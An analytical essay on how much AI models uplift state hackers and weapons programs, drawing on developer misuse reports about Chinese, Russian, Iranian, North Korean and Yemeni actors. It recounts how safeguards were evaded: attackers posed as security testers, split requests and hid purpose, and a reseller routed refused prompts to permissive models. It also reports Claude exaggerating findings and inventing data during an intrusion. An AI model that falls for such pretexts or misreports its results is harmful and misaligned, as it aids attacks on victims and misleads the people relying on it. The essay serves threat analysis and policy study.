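State hackers also use American models directly, although the developers forbid it and ban the accounts they find. That the hackers go to this trouble suggests they find the models at least somewhat useful. It is harder to tell how much they gain, because that depends on what the models did for them and what they could have used instead.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

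In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempted intrusions at about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. The group seems to have passed some of its access to other teams, who could continue the spying.

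The hackers ran many copies of Claude Code in parallel. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which included looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or taking particular data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The hackers got around Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defenses.

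Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's uplift depends on what the hackers could have done without it, not just on its share of the work. If Claude did 85% of the work, each operator could in principle handle about 6.7 times as much as someone doing everything by hand. But the group relied mostly on free security-testing tools, and hackers without AI would have automated some of the same work with ordinary scripts. The uplift also depends on what another model could have done. If an open-weight model could have handled 75% of the work, each operator could have managed four times as much as by hand, so Claude would have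 raised their output by about two-thirds, and if that model could also have handled 85%, Claude would have added nothing.

Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other security firms look for the same attackers. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. It didn't report what the group did after losing its accounts, which would be some of the best evidence of how much the group had needed Claude.

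### The Russian campaign of 2026

Anthropic gives a fuller account of a Russian group, GTG-20006, in its September 2026 misuse report. The company says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, defense bodies and drone manufacturers.

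The group stole email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, which revealed the suppliers and an unannounced product. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

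The group used AI throughout the operation, from building lists of targets to organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, though a person still made each targeting decision. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that this takes away an advantage for defenders, because each new detection used to force attackers into slow and costly work. But it says only that attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory".

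In a separate report in July, Microsoft had described the method the group used against hotel guests. That makes it more likely that Anthropic described the campaign correctly, but it doesn't help show how much of the group's success was due to Claude.

GTG-20006's use of Claude is still fairly strong evidence that experienced state hackers find it useful. The group built its routine work around Claude and kept refining the instructions it gave the model. If Claude had been useless, the group would presumably have noticed and stopped using it.

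The case is weaker evidence about the most capable models. All the hacking cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have additional safeguards against it. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. A state that used Opus in August may therefore have had a reasonable substitute for at least part of the work, even if it had none for Mythos.

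### Iranian and North Korean cases

Google has described steady growth in state hackers' use of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reports productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* adds that groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had come to rely on language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use by attackers. These phrases describe how much hackers use AI, but a group that uses a tool every day may still be able to replace it quickly.

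LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* gives more detail on Iran and North Korea. It draws on a report by the security company TrendAI, which combines the company's own research with earlier investigations. One Iranian group used Google's Gemini to find email addresses, research people and think of plausible reasons to contact them. Another, CyberAv3ngers, asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment and its default passwords, and about electricity grids and contractors in Jordan. American authorities link that group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

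North Korean operatives have used AI to get hired by foreign companies under false identities. They altered their faces on camera, had AI write their CVs and used language models to answer technical questions during live interviews. These jobs earn money for the government and give the operatives access to company systems. The US Justice Department has described a scheme in which North Korean workers got remote jobs at more than 100 American companies and, in at least one case, reached sensitive technical information at a defense contractor. TrendAI does not establish that AI helped with all of those jobs.

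Most of these tasks don't require a frontier model. An open-weight model can write a CV or tailor an email, and factory-set passwords are often in the device's manual. The NCSC, the British government's cybersecurity agency, judged in 2024 that AI was already helping attackers research targets and deceive people, so models much older than today's were evidently good enough to help. A North Korean worker who would otherwise fail an interview in English could gain a lot from using AI rather than none, but ChatGPT or Gemini probably adds little over a model the worker could download.

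A case from OpenAI suggests that some operations go ahead even if the model refuses to help. According to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, a ChatGPT user who had described faking the death of a Chinese dissident asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags attacking Takaichi appeared on a forum for Japanese artists when she took office in late October 2025. If the same people were responsible, they wrote the plan themselves or got help elsewhere, although ChatGPT might have given them a better one.

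Microsoft and OpenAI have also jointly reported that groups from the same four countries tried out language models. This is much weaker evidence of a gain than GTG-20006 building an operation around a model.

### How Anthropic judges uplift

In its September report, Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. In the Russian case, the automatic rewriting of malware is evidence of speed, and the number of organizations attacked is evidence of scale. The group's work on the drone software might count as depth, since few hackers are experts in drone vision.

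These criteria are useful for describing a campaign, but they are not a controlled measurement. To know how much harm AI added, Anthropic would need to know what the same group would have done without AI, and it has no comparison group. The hackers behind GTG-20006 may have been highly capable before they used Claude. Even a perfect estimate of the harm AI added would not measure marginal uplift, which is how much Claude adds over the best alternative. A controlled test would give similar teams the same targets, with Claude for some, the best alternative for others, and no AI for the rest.

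Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, and cautions that these cases "aren't typical misuse". If, say, five groups in a hundred gained a great deal from Claude, a report on those five would show little about the other 95. The report also omits groups that Anthropic failed to detect, which may include the most skilled ones.

Anthropic sees only what happens on its own platform. A group might use Claude for one step and DeepSeek for the next, and Anthropic would have no record of the second. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said the Chinese campaign probably reflected how attackers use frontier models in general. If so, GTG-1002 could perhaps have run much the same campaign on a rival's model, in which case Claude added less than its share of the work suggests.

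Some security firms that monitor potential victims are less impressed. InfoCom's *Τι δείχνει η πρόσφατη έκθεση APT του κέντρου έρευνας της ESET* (2026), a Greek news article, covers the security company ESET's findings for April to September 2026. ESET found several cases of advanced hacking groups using AI, mainly to save effort on jobs such as writing malware and creating decoy websites, but it did not find that AI had substantially changed the threat from such groups. This is compatible with Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic picked out the most striking uses of its own model, while ESET judged the whole field, where a few striking campaigns may make little difference.

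Attack counts don't settle how much AI helps state hackers either. TeamT5 saw attacks by Chinese state-linked groups more than double, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026) reports that another firm, Trellix, detected 41.4% less Chinese state activity between April and September. Trellix warned that its figure might reflect new targets or poorer visibility rather than fewer attacks. One Chinese group had stayed hidden in an Asian telecommunications company's network for more than four years. If AI helps hackers avoid detection, it could even lower the number of attacks that firms count.

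### From use to gain

Hackers' choices do provide some information about uplift. Suppose that a group can use an American model, A, or its best alternative, B. Let V be the value it expects from each model and C the cost of using it, including the price, the effort of getting around safeguards and the risk of exposure. The group will choose the American model if

V_A − C_A > V_B − C_B

which is the same as

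V_A − V_B > C_A − C_B

The left side of the second line is the advantage the group expects from the American model, and the right side is the extra cost of using it. The choice therefore shows only that the expected advantage is greater than the extra cost. If the extra cost is 1, the expected advantage could be 2 or 200.

For some hackers, Claude costs little more than a free model. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys, or access codes, stolen from paying customers. His choice of Claude is therefore weak evidence of how much better it was than a free model.

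An intelligence service can lose much more by using an American model, because it reveals its work to an American company. Anthropic saw enough of GTG-20006's planning to identify its targets, and it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities when it considers this appropriate. The group could have hidden its requests from Anthropic by running an open-weight model on its own computers. If it understood the risk and used Claude anyway, it must have expected a considerable advantage. But it may have underestimated the chance of getting caught.

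TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that China's Ministry of State Security has warned that reaching American models through unofficial resellers carries risks, including spying, weak encryption and sellers who secretly substitute a different model. Anthropic found one group selling cheap access to "Claude" while sending customers' requests to another model. Some hackers who believe they are using an American model may therefore be using something else.

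The formula also uses the value a group expects, which may differ from the value it gets. Anthropic's September report includes nine propaganda operations, several with links to governments, that used Claude to write articles, run networks of fake accounts or manage staff. Claude may have saved these operators time, but most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest real audiences came through state media, such as radio stations and television channels that the operators could already use.

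The evidence refutes the strongest version of the argument for leaving states out, which is that state hackers gain nothing from an American model. Experienced groups would be unlikely to keep building operations around Claude if it were no use to them, and Claude carried out much of the work in intrusions that succeeded. The weaker version, that they gain little compared with their other options, could still be true, but these cases don't support it. A developer who relies on it would have to show that the hackers could have done nearly as well with another model.

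### Do states with weaker AI depend more on American models?

If domestic models are good substitutes for American ones, hackers from countries without them should depend more on foreign models. TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* (October 2026) compares China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to explain why their hackers adopt AI in different ways. It ranks China's AI industry as the strongest of the four. Iran has pursued a national AI strategy since 2021, but sanctions and isolation have severely limited it, according to Recorded Future (2026).

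In the documented cases, hackers from all four countries use commercial AI, and Chinese groups are behind some of the most ambitious uses of Claude even though they have the best domestic models. One explanation is that skilled hackers get more out of a strong model. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne says that China has spent a decade building up its hacker training through investment and competitions. Another explanation is that China has more hackers, so more of them appear in developers' reports.

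But how often a group uses a model and how many accounts it has are poor measures of dependence, which is how much the group would lose without the model. A Chinese group might use Claude every day and lose little by switching to Kimi K3, while an Iranian group might use Gemini only once a week, but for the one job it can't do any other way.

One case in TrendAI's report comes closer to testing whether hackers depend on American models. A hacker was using an American AI service to steal passwords and move through a network, and switched to a Chinese one when the American service stopped working reliably. TrendAI couldn't identify who was behind the attack. It concluded that defenders shouldn't assume that cutting off one provider will stop an attacker. The switch shows that the hacker had an alternative, but not that the alternative worked as well. The hacker may well have preferred the American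 service, having started with it.

Iran and North Korea can also use Chinese models. Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at TrendAI, says that state-backed attackers don't need to own the most advanced models because "what matters is access". A state with a weak AI industry therefore doesn't necessarily depend on American companies.

Some state hackers may also not need AI for their most serious operations. TrendAI's (2026) summary of state hacking in the first half of the year describes AI use by groups aligned with China and North Korea, but its entries for Russia and Iran don't mention AI. Those entries include a Russian group's use of a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office and Iranian attackers' tampering with fuel-tank gauges in the United States. The hackers may have used AI without TrendAI noticing. Still, state groups carried out attacks like these before language models could hack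 well, so the baseline for some less wealthy states is higher than their AI industries would suggest.

### Has AI narrowed the gap between states and individuals?

In its September report, Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual hackers. It says that state and criminal groups now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. Google has made a similar claim, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

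Some of Anthropic's cases look alike on paper.

| Campaign | Operators | Organizations targeted | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of successful intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Group with links to Russian state espionage | More than 20 | Email from at least 8 organizations, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Access to an education company and a retailer; citizen records from a government agency |
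| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political hacker | 42 | Access to at least 14 organizations |

The lone hacker in the last row got into a third of his targets, which included European political parties, media and think tanks. GTG-10007's operators seem to have been a small team, but one of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. The material they gathered matched the interests of a state intelligence service, though Anthropic doesn't say that they worked for the Chinese government.

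The table makes the comparison look more convincing than it is. A political party's website is usually easier to break into than a defense ministry, so the number of victims is a poor measure of skill. Anthropic chose the most notable individuals, and it may not have detected the best state operations. States also have advantages that AI does little to reduce. They can protect their hackers from arrest, wait years for an opportunity, and use stolen military secrets themselves, whereas a lone hacker with the plans for a drone's vision system would have to find a buyer.

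Anthropic is probably right that AI has reduced the advantage of having a large staff. If so, the best-resourced agencies gain relatively less than individuals do, because the agencies already had people to do the work the model now does. This somewhat supports the argument for leaving advanced states out, but a proportionally smaller gain for a large agency can still add more harm than a larger one for an individual.

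Anthropic's claim suggests that Claude could add more to less advanced state programs. If one person with stolen access codes can run a campaign against 42 organizations, a small government unit with few specialists could presumably do at least as much. It would also have more time, legal protection and somebody to use what it stole. Anyone can already download the software that coordinates AI agents during an attack, and several of the groups in Anthropic's report did so. Such a unit may therefore lack little except a good enough model. How much Claude would add depends on how much worse the unit would do with the best open-weight model it could afford to run.

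## Which less advanced weapons programs stand to gain?

A small hacking unit needs little besides computers and a good model. A program that builds weapons also needs laboratories, materials and people who can use them, and a model can supply only some of what those people know. Programs with money, facilities and intent but too few specialists may therefore gain the most. A program that also has the specialists has little left to gain, and one without a laboratory can't act on a model's advice.

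A short calculation with invented numbers shows what the hypothesis assumes. Let k be the chance that a program has the knowledge it needs, and m the chance that it has the materials, equipment and facilities. If it needs both and they are independent, its chance of success is k × m. Suppose that an AI model closes half of any gap in knowledge and leaves m unchanged. Then

gain = m × (1 − k) / 2

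| Program | k | m | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Good facilities, few specialists | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Halfway on both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Advanced | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The program with good facilities and few specialists gains more than twice as much as the one that is halfway on both. So the gain depends less on a program's overall level than on whether it has plenty of what a model can't provide and little of what it can.

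This result assumes that the model closes half of any gap. Tests with trained scientists suggest that people with some prior knowledge may gain more from a model. If the model instead closed a share of the gap equal to k, the gains would be about 0.01, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.04, in the order of the table. The largest gain is smaller, and the advanced program now gains more than the one with no laboratory, but the uneven program still gains the most.

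### What held back the Soviet Union and Iraq

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past biological weapons programs, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that analysts have paid too much attention to materials and written knowledge. In her account, it was harder for programs to acquire the skills that people and teams build up over years, and to manage staff in a way that let them share those skills.

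The Soviet program had almost every material advantage. It ran from the 1920s to the early 1990s and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In the 1970s, after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that secretly expanded the work. The program produced weapons, but its more ambitious genetic engineering projects took many years and achieved less than their sponsors wanted. An official campaign against genetics had held back Soviet biology for a generation, and secrecy kept teams from learning from one another. When a plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, took over a production process from a military site, it had the written procedures but also needed experienced staff from military laboratories, and even then the work took years.

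Iraq's program was much smaller. After a failed start in the 1970s, it resumed in the mid-1980s with a core of scientists who had little experience with weapons. Iraq bought much of its equipment and starting material from foreign suppliers. By the 1991 Gulf War it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, but outside experts have generally judged these weapons crude. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the program's weakness to inexperience, the isolation that came with secrecy, and managers who demanded quick results from frightened staff.

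| Obstacle | Soviet Union | Iraq | Could a model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Strong in most fields, weak in genetics | Few specialists | Yes |
| Hands-on skill | Experienced teams, but hard to move between sites | Little | Partly, mostly with working out what went wrong |
| Isolation of scientists | Severe between institutes | Severe from outside experts | Partly |
| Management and politics | Interference with science, rigid plans | Fear, pressure for quick results | Very little |
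| Materials and equipment | Own industry | Imports, some of which suppliers refused | Not directly |

Iraq fits the hypothesis fairly well. It had money, buildings, materials and intent, but lacked specialists. The war came about five years after the program resumed, so advice that saved even one year might have changed what Iraq had ready. But advice would not have stopped its managers from frightening their staff. If a program also needs competent management and has a 0.5 chance of getting it, every figure in the earlier table falls by half, and the gain drops from 0.28 to 0.14.

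A less obvious way a model could help is by partly making up for the isolation that secrecy imposes on a program's scientists. A researcher whose government forbids her to consult colleagues at another institute can still ask a model, at least if it runs on her own institute's computers.

The Soviet case also makes it doubtful that any program belongs in the advanced row for every project. Biopreparat, one of the largest programs in history, had long experience with established weapons but still lacked some knowledge it needed when it moved on to genetic engineering.

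### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Developers' policies treat mid-level state programs as a serious concern. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold called CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's May 2025 policy, a model would cross it if it could "substantially uplift" the ability of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" to develop such weapons. The policy's examples of such uplift are designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers.

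A company would set such a threshold only if it believed that expert teams could learn something from a model. OpenAI's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons reflects a similar assumption, since it covers models that enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. In setting these thresholds, neither company claimed that its current models could do this.

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold twice since then.

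| Policy | Who gets the help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 2.1 and 2.2, from March 2025 (CBRN-4) | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop any of the four kinds of weapon |
| Versions 3.0 to 3.2, from February 2026 (CB-2) | Moderately resourced threat actors, such as teams with expert support | Significantly help them make and use new chemical or biological weapons |
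| Versions 3.3 and 3.4, from May 2026 (CB-2) | Well-resourced teams | Stand in for a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |

Footnotes to Anthropic's current policy clarify the last row. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities, but lack specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. This is close to the uneven program in the hypothesis, which has money and trained staff but lacks the rare expert. The weapons in question could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, whereas Anthropic's February risk report described harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19, so the newer threshold is slightly easier to reach in this respect.

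In other respects, CB-2 is much narrower than CBRN-4. It no longer mentions states, though a state program could still be such a team. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as faster work on known weapons. Iraq in the 1980s worked with known agents. A model that would have greatly sped up that program would have counted toward CBRN-4, but it would not count toward the current CB-2. Anthropic's other threshold, CB-1, does cover known weapons, but it concerns help to people with basic technical training. The protections that CB-1 triggers apply to everyone who uses the product, including a program like Iraq's. But neither threshold requires Anthropic to find out how much such a program would gain.

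Anthropic said it made the May revision to more closely track the threat it was worried about. According to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the change clarified what Anthropic had always intended, and the reasons for thinking that earlier models fell below the old threshold would also place them below the new one.

That may well be true of those earlier models, but the reverse argument is harder to make. In its June system card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the new threshold but also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds close to crossing the CBRN-4 threshold as worded, although Anthropic may mean something weaker by "significantly" than it did by "substantially".

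### Has any model crossed it?

Anthropic has not found that any of its models crosses CB-2. The most recent judgement concerns Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported on 10 November that Anthropic released it together with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

The evidence for the judgement comes largely from exercises in which small teams used the model to produce research plans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes some of the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model, as did 14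 of 16 in an exercise on rare earths.

None of the plans has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The highest-rated plan came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that expertise in the field still mattered. A program with good laboratories might save two weeks on planning but lose months finding out that the plan doesn't work.

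thezvi agrees with the judgement but complains that nobody can tell what result would have changed it. MCNAIR came to a similar view of the previous model, Mythos 5.1. It thought a crossing unlikely on the public evidence, but noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests that mattered most, and that only three assessed the chemical side. It also found no sign that Anthropic had let an outside group check the conclusion before release.

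MCNAIR also criticizes an automated test on designing RNA sequences, estimating that the people in it had two to ten times the resources of the model they competed against. Anthropic gave the model a budget of a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. The people had two to three hours, and Anthropic pays comparable scientists $150 to $250 an hour. Models tend to do better on hard problems with more computing, and a state program with millions of dollars would spend more than $50, so the test may understate what such a program could get from the model.

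### The biological cases of 2026

Exercises that test what a model might do for a weapons program can't show whether anyone is trying to use one that way. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as it knew, no company had published such evidence from its own platform before. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and did not claim that they intended harm.

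| Who used Claude | Research | State link that Anthropic reports | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a covert reseller's platform | Changing the properties of chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | State-sponsored grant, with work planned at a military institute | Not named |
| A researcher outside the United States | How bird flu adapts to mammals | None stated beyond a credible institution | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 |
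| One customer of another reseller | How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | State-associated disease laboratory | Opus 5 |
| A researcher studying venoms | A catalogue of toxins, and software to design variants | State-supported research program | Not named |
| A researcher redesigning toxins | Toxins and a protein from a dangerous virus | National research program with state priorities | Not named |

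The reseller's platform in the chikungunya case served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. They worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so the platform sent their requests through computers in the United States. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests for help with the grant application. The platform's developer responded by using more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse, and tested before each release that such prompts never reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit writing about the research.

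These scientists were evidently willing to use a substitute for the most sensitive questions. Claude provided no marginal uplift on those questions because it didn't answer them, but it might have provided some without the classifier. The developer kept Claude for everything it would answer, which suggests that the scientists or their supplier thought it was better than the alternatives, or at least worth the trouble of hiding their use of it.

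The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about study design, data analysis and the order in which to do experiments. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and Anthropic estimated that the weaker ones gave mainly clerical help. Sonnet 4 was about a year old by then, much longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up. The researcher could probably have downloaded a model at least as good, so the marginal uplift in this case may have been close to zero.

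Opus 5 did more, drafting the whole application for the research on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The classifiers didn't block this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The case is consistent with Anthropic's placement of Opus 5 at CB-1 rather than CB-2, since the laboratory apparently had its own experts. Claude saved them time on paperwork and planning, but the case doesn't show that it gave them an ability they had lacked.

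The classifier did little to hinder the two toxin researchers. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices from known weapons capable of mass casualties, not to stop experts from working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A safeguard aimed at novices therefore leaves much of an expert program's work unrestricted, even when it works as intended.

These cases also bear on Anthropic's earlier exclusion of states. The company says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous biology. It says the evidence for its current models is no longer certain. If both claims are right, the exclusion was reasonable in 2025 but had lost much of its support a year later.

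Anthropic guards its strongest models more closely. Help Net Security reports that Fable blocks most biology research requests and passes them to Opus 5, and that organizations must apply through a verification program to use Mythos. Anthropic has recently loosened these limits somewhat. It expanded the verification program, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, though the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. A state program that gets past the location checks can still use Opus 5, the model that drafted the application, with whatever protections Opus 5 has.

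### Weapons developers or ordinary scientists?

Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defense at the Pentagon under President Obama, sees the cases as examples of state weapons developers using AI. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), is more cautious. Anthropic, the most cautious of the three, presents the cases as evidence that institutions linked to states of concern do research with both peaceful and military uses and evade its controls to use Claude for it.

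This research could have innocent purposes. Learning how bird flu adapts to mammals could help health authorities recognize a dangerous strain early. Venom research has led to painkillers. Military institutes study mosquito-borne viruses because soldiers catch them, and the US Army once developed its own chikungunya vaccine. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity tied to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

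Biopreparat's history supports Weber's reading. The organization looked civilian, and most of its scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who defected in 1992, as saying that some learned the real purpose only after a promotion. So even a complete record of what a researcher asked Claude might not show what the government wanted the research for, because the researcher might not know.

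Secrecy is weak evidence that a group works on weapons, because scientists in a country that Anthropic does not serve have to hide their location to use Claude at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of state-linked groups doing such research are working on weapons, and that all of those groups hide their identity, as do 80% of the innocent ones. Finding that a group hides its identity would then raise the probability that it works on weapons only from 5% to about 6%. If only 10% of innocent groups hid theirs, the probability would rise to about 34%.

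Some details are harder to explain innocently. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. Those reports went to the program that paid for the work, so the researcher was probably not just hiding unpublished results from rivals, as scientists sometimes do. In the venom case, Anthropic says that international compliance assessments have already raised concerns about research in that country on the same class of toxins, and about the use of AI to turn them into weapons. This justifies an investigation but doesn't establish that the researcher is developing weapons.

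The disagreement over what the scientists intended matters less for the question of uplift than it seems. They were trained researchers, with a reported link to a state in four of the five cases, and they still wanted Claude's help. We can't tell from these cases how much a weapons program would have gained from the same help, because nobody knows whether one was involved.

### Rockets, drones and targeting software

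The purpose is clearer in the conventional weapons cases. Anthropic describes six: three in China, two in Russia and one in northern Yemen.

The group in Yemen worked on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of other missiles. It used Claude Code in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work into pieces, and some requests got through. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

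Anthropic doesn't name an organization behind the group. The Houthis are an armed movement that governs most of northern Yemen, and United Nations experts have repeatedly reported that they receive missile parts and expertise from Iran, which denies arming them. If the group worked for the Houthis, it was part of something close to a state program.

This is the best example so far of the uneven program. The group had hardware, a place to test it and some expertise, but was short of people to write guidance software. The failed test shows how much work remained after Claude had written the code. The group had also built simulation tools that work offline, so banning its Claude accounts did not remove everything it had gained.

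The other three development cases vary in how close they were to a state.

* A Chinese researcher with links to military research institutions used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
* A user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defense manufacturer had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, then had it play a hostile reviewer and improved the draft in response.
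* A small Russian team used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones and tested it on real components. Anthropic considers the members freelancers and could not verify their claims of state funding.

The researcher working on air defenses also ran a separate model on an internal network and connected the finished software to it. This user had an alternative but still chose Claude for much of the development. Anthropic doesn't identify the other model, and the choice doesn't show how much better Claude was, but it does suggest that a program can have its own model and still lack one good enough for the work.

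The remaining two cases involved procurement and intelligence rather than building weapons. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries for European-made goods and to draft requests that hid the real buyers. Claude also helped him write briefings for his director, in which he openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. In China, a defense intelligence writer used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons and identify who supplied their parts.

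None of the six is Iranian, but Anthropic does describe an actor linked to Iran who used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, drawing on public sources such as ship transponders and captions on military photographs. This is help with using weapons rather than making them, but it might still matter a good deal to a state with many missiles and few intelligence analysts.

Anthropic says that across the cases of weapons development, the users already had hardware expertise and access to hardware. This pattern is consistent with the hypothesis, but Anthropic found these users because they were active enough to notice. Groups without hardware may have tried and given up early, and the most advanced programs may have used their own models or avoided detection. Nor do the cases show how much these users could have done with open-weight models, which can also write a good deal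 of software.

### Different weapons, different bottlenecks

How much a program gains also depends on what it is trying to build.

| Weapon | Usual bottleneck | Where a model might help | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Knowledge and laboratory skill | Advice across fields, finding errors, saving time | Practiced staff and good management |
| Chemical | Controlled ingredients and safe production in quantity | Planning, finding suppliers | The ingredients and the plant |
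| Nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Engineering software, purchasing, concealment | The material and the facilities to make it |
| Radiological | A strong radioactive source | Very little | The source |
| Missiles and drones | Engineering, testing and specialized parts | Control software, analysis of failed tests | Parts and test flights |

Iraq allows a rough comparison because it pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the same time. It made chemical weapons in quantity and used them against Iran and against Kurdish civilians. Its biological weapons were crude. Its nuclear program employed thousands of people but had not made enough material for a bomb by 1991. Better advice might have improved the biological weapons considerably, but the nuclear program would still have had to build and run large plants.

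The earlier formula illustrates the difference. With invented values of 0.3 for knowledge and 0.8 for materials, a biological program gains 0.28. A missile program with values of 0.5 and 0.6 gains 0.15, and a nuclear program with values of 0.8 and 0.1 gains 0.01.

The Russian procurement case is a reason not to treat access to the materials as fixed, however. If a model also helped the nuclear program buy restricted equipment, and raised its chance of getting the materials from 0.10 to 0.15, the gain would be 0.055 instead of 0.01. Most of that gain would come from clerical work such as finding suppliers and drafting emails, which Anthropic notes is hard to detect because each request looks mundane. An open-weight model can probably do this work nearly as well, so a frontier model might still add little.

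Anthropic's thresholds only partly match these bottlenecks. Biological and chemical weapons have thresholds, conventional weapons have none, and nuclear and radiological weapons have had none since version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold for automated research lists weapons development as a field where rapid progress could threaten international security, but Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research. It has separately introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and its new tests of conventional weapons tasks show steady progress from one model to the next.

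### Which states might be in the middle?

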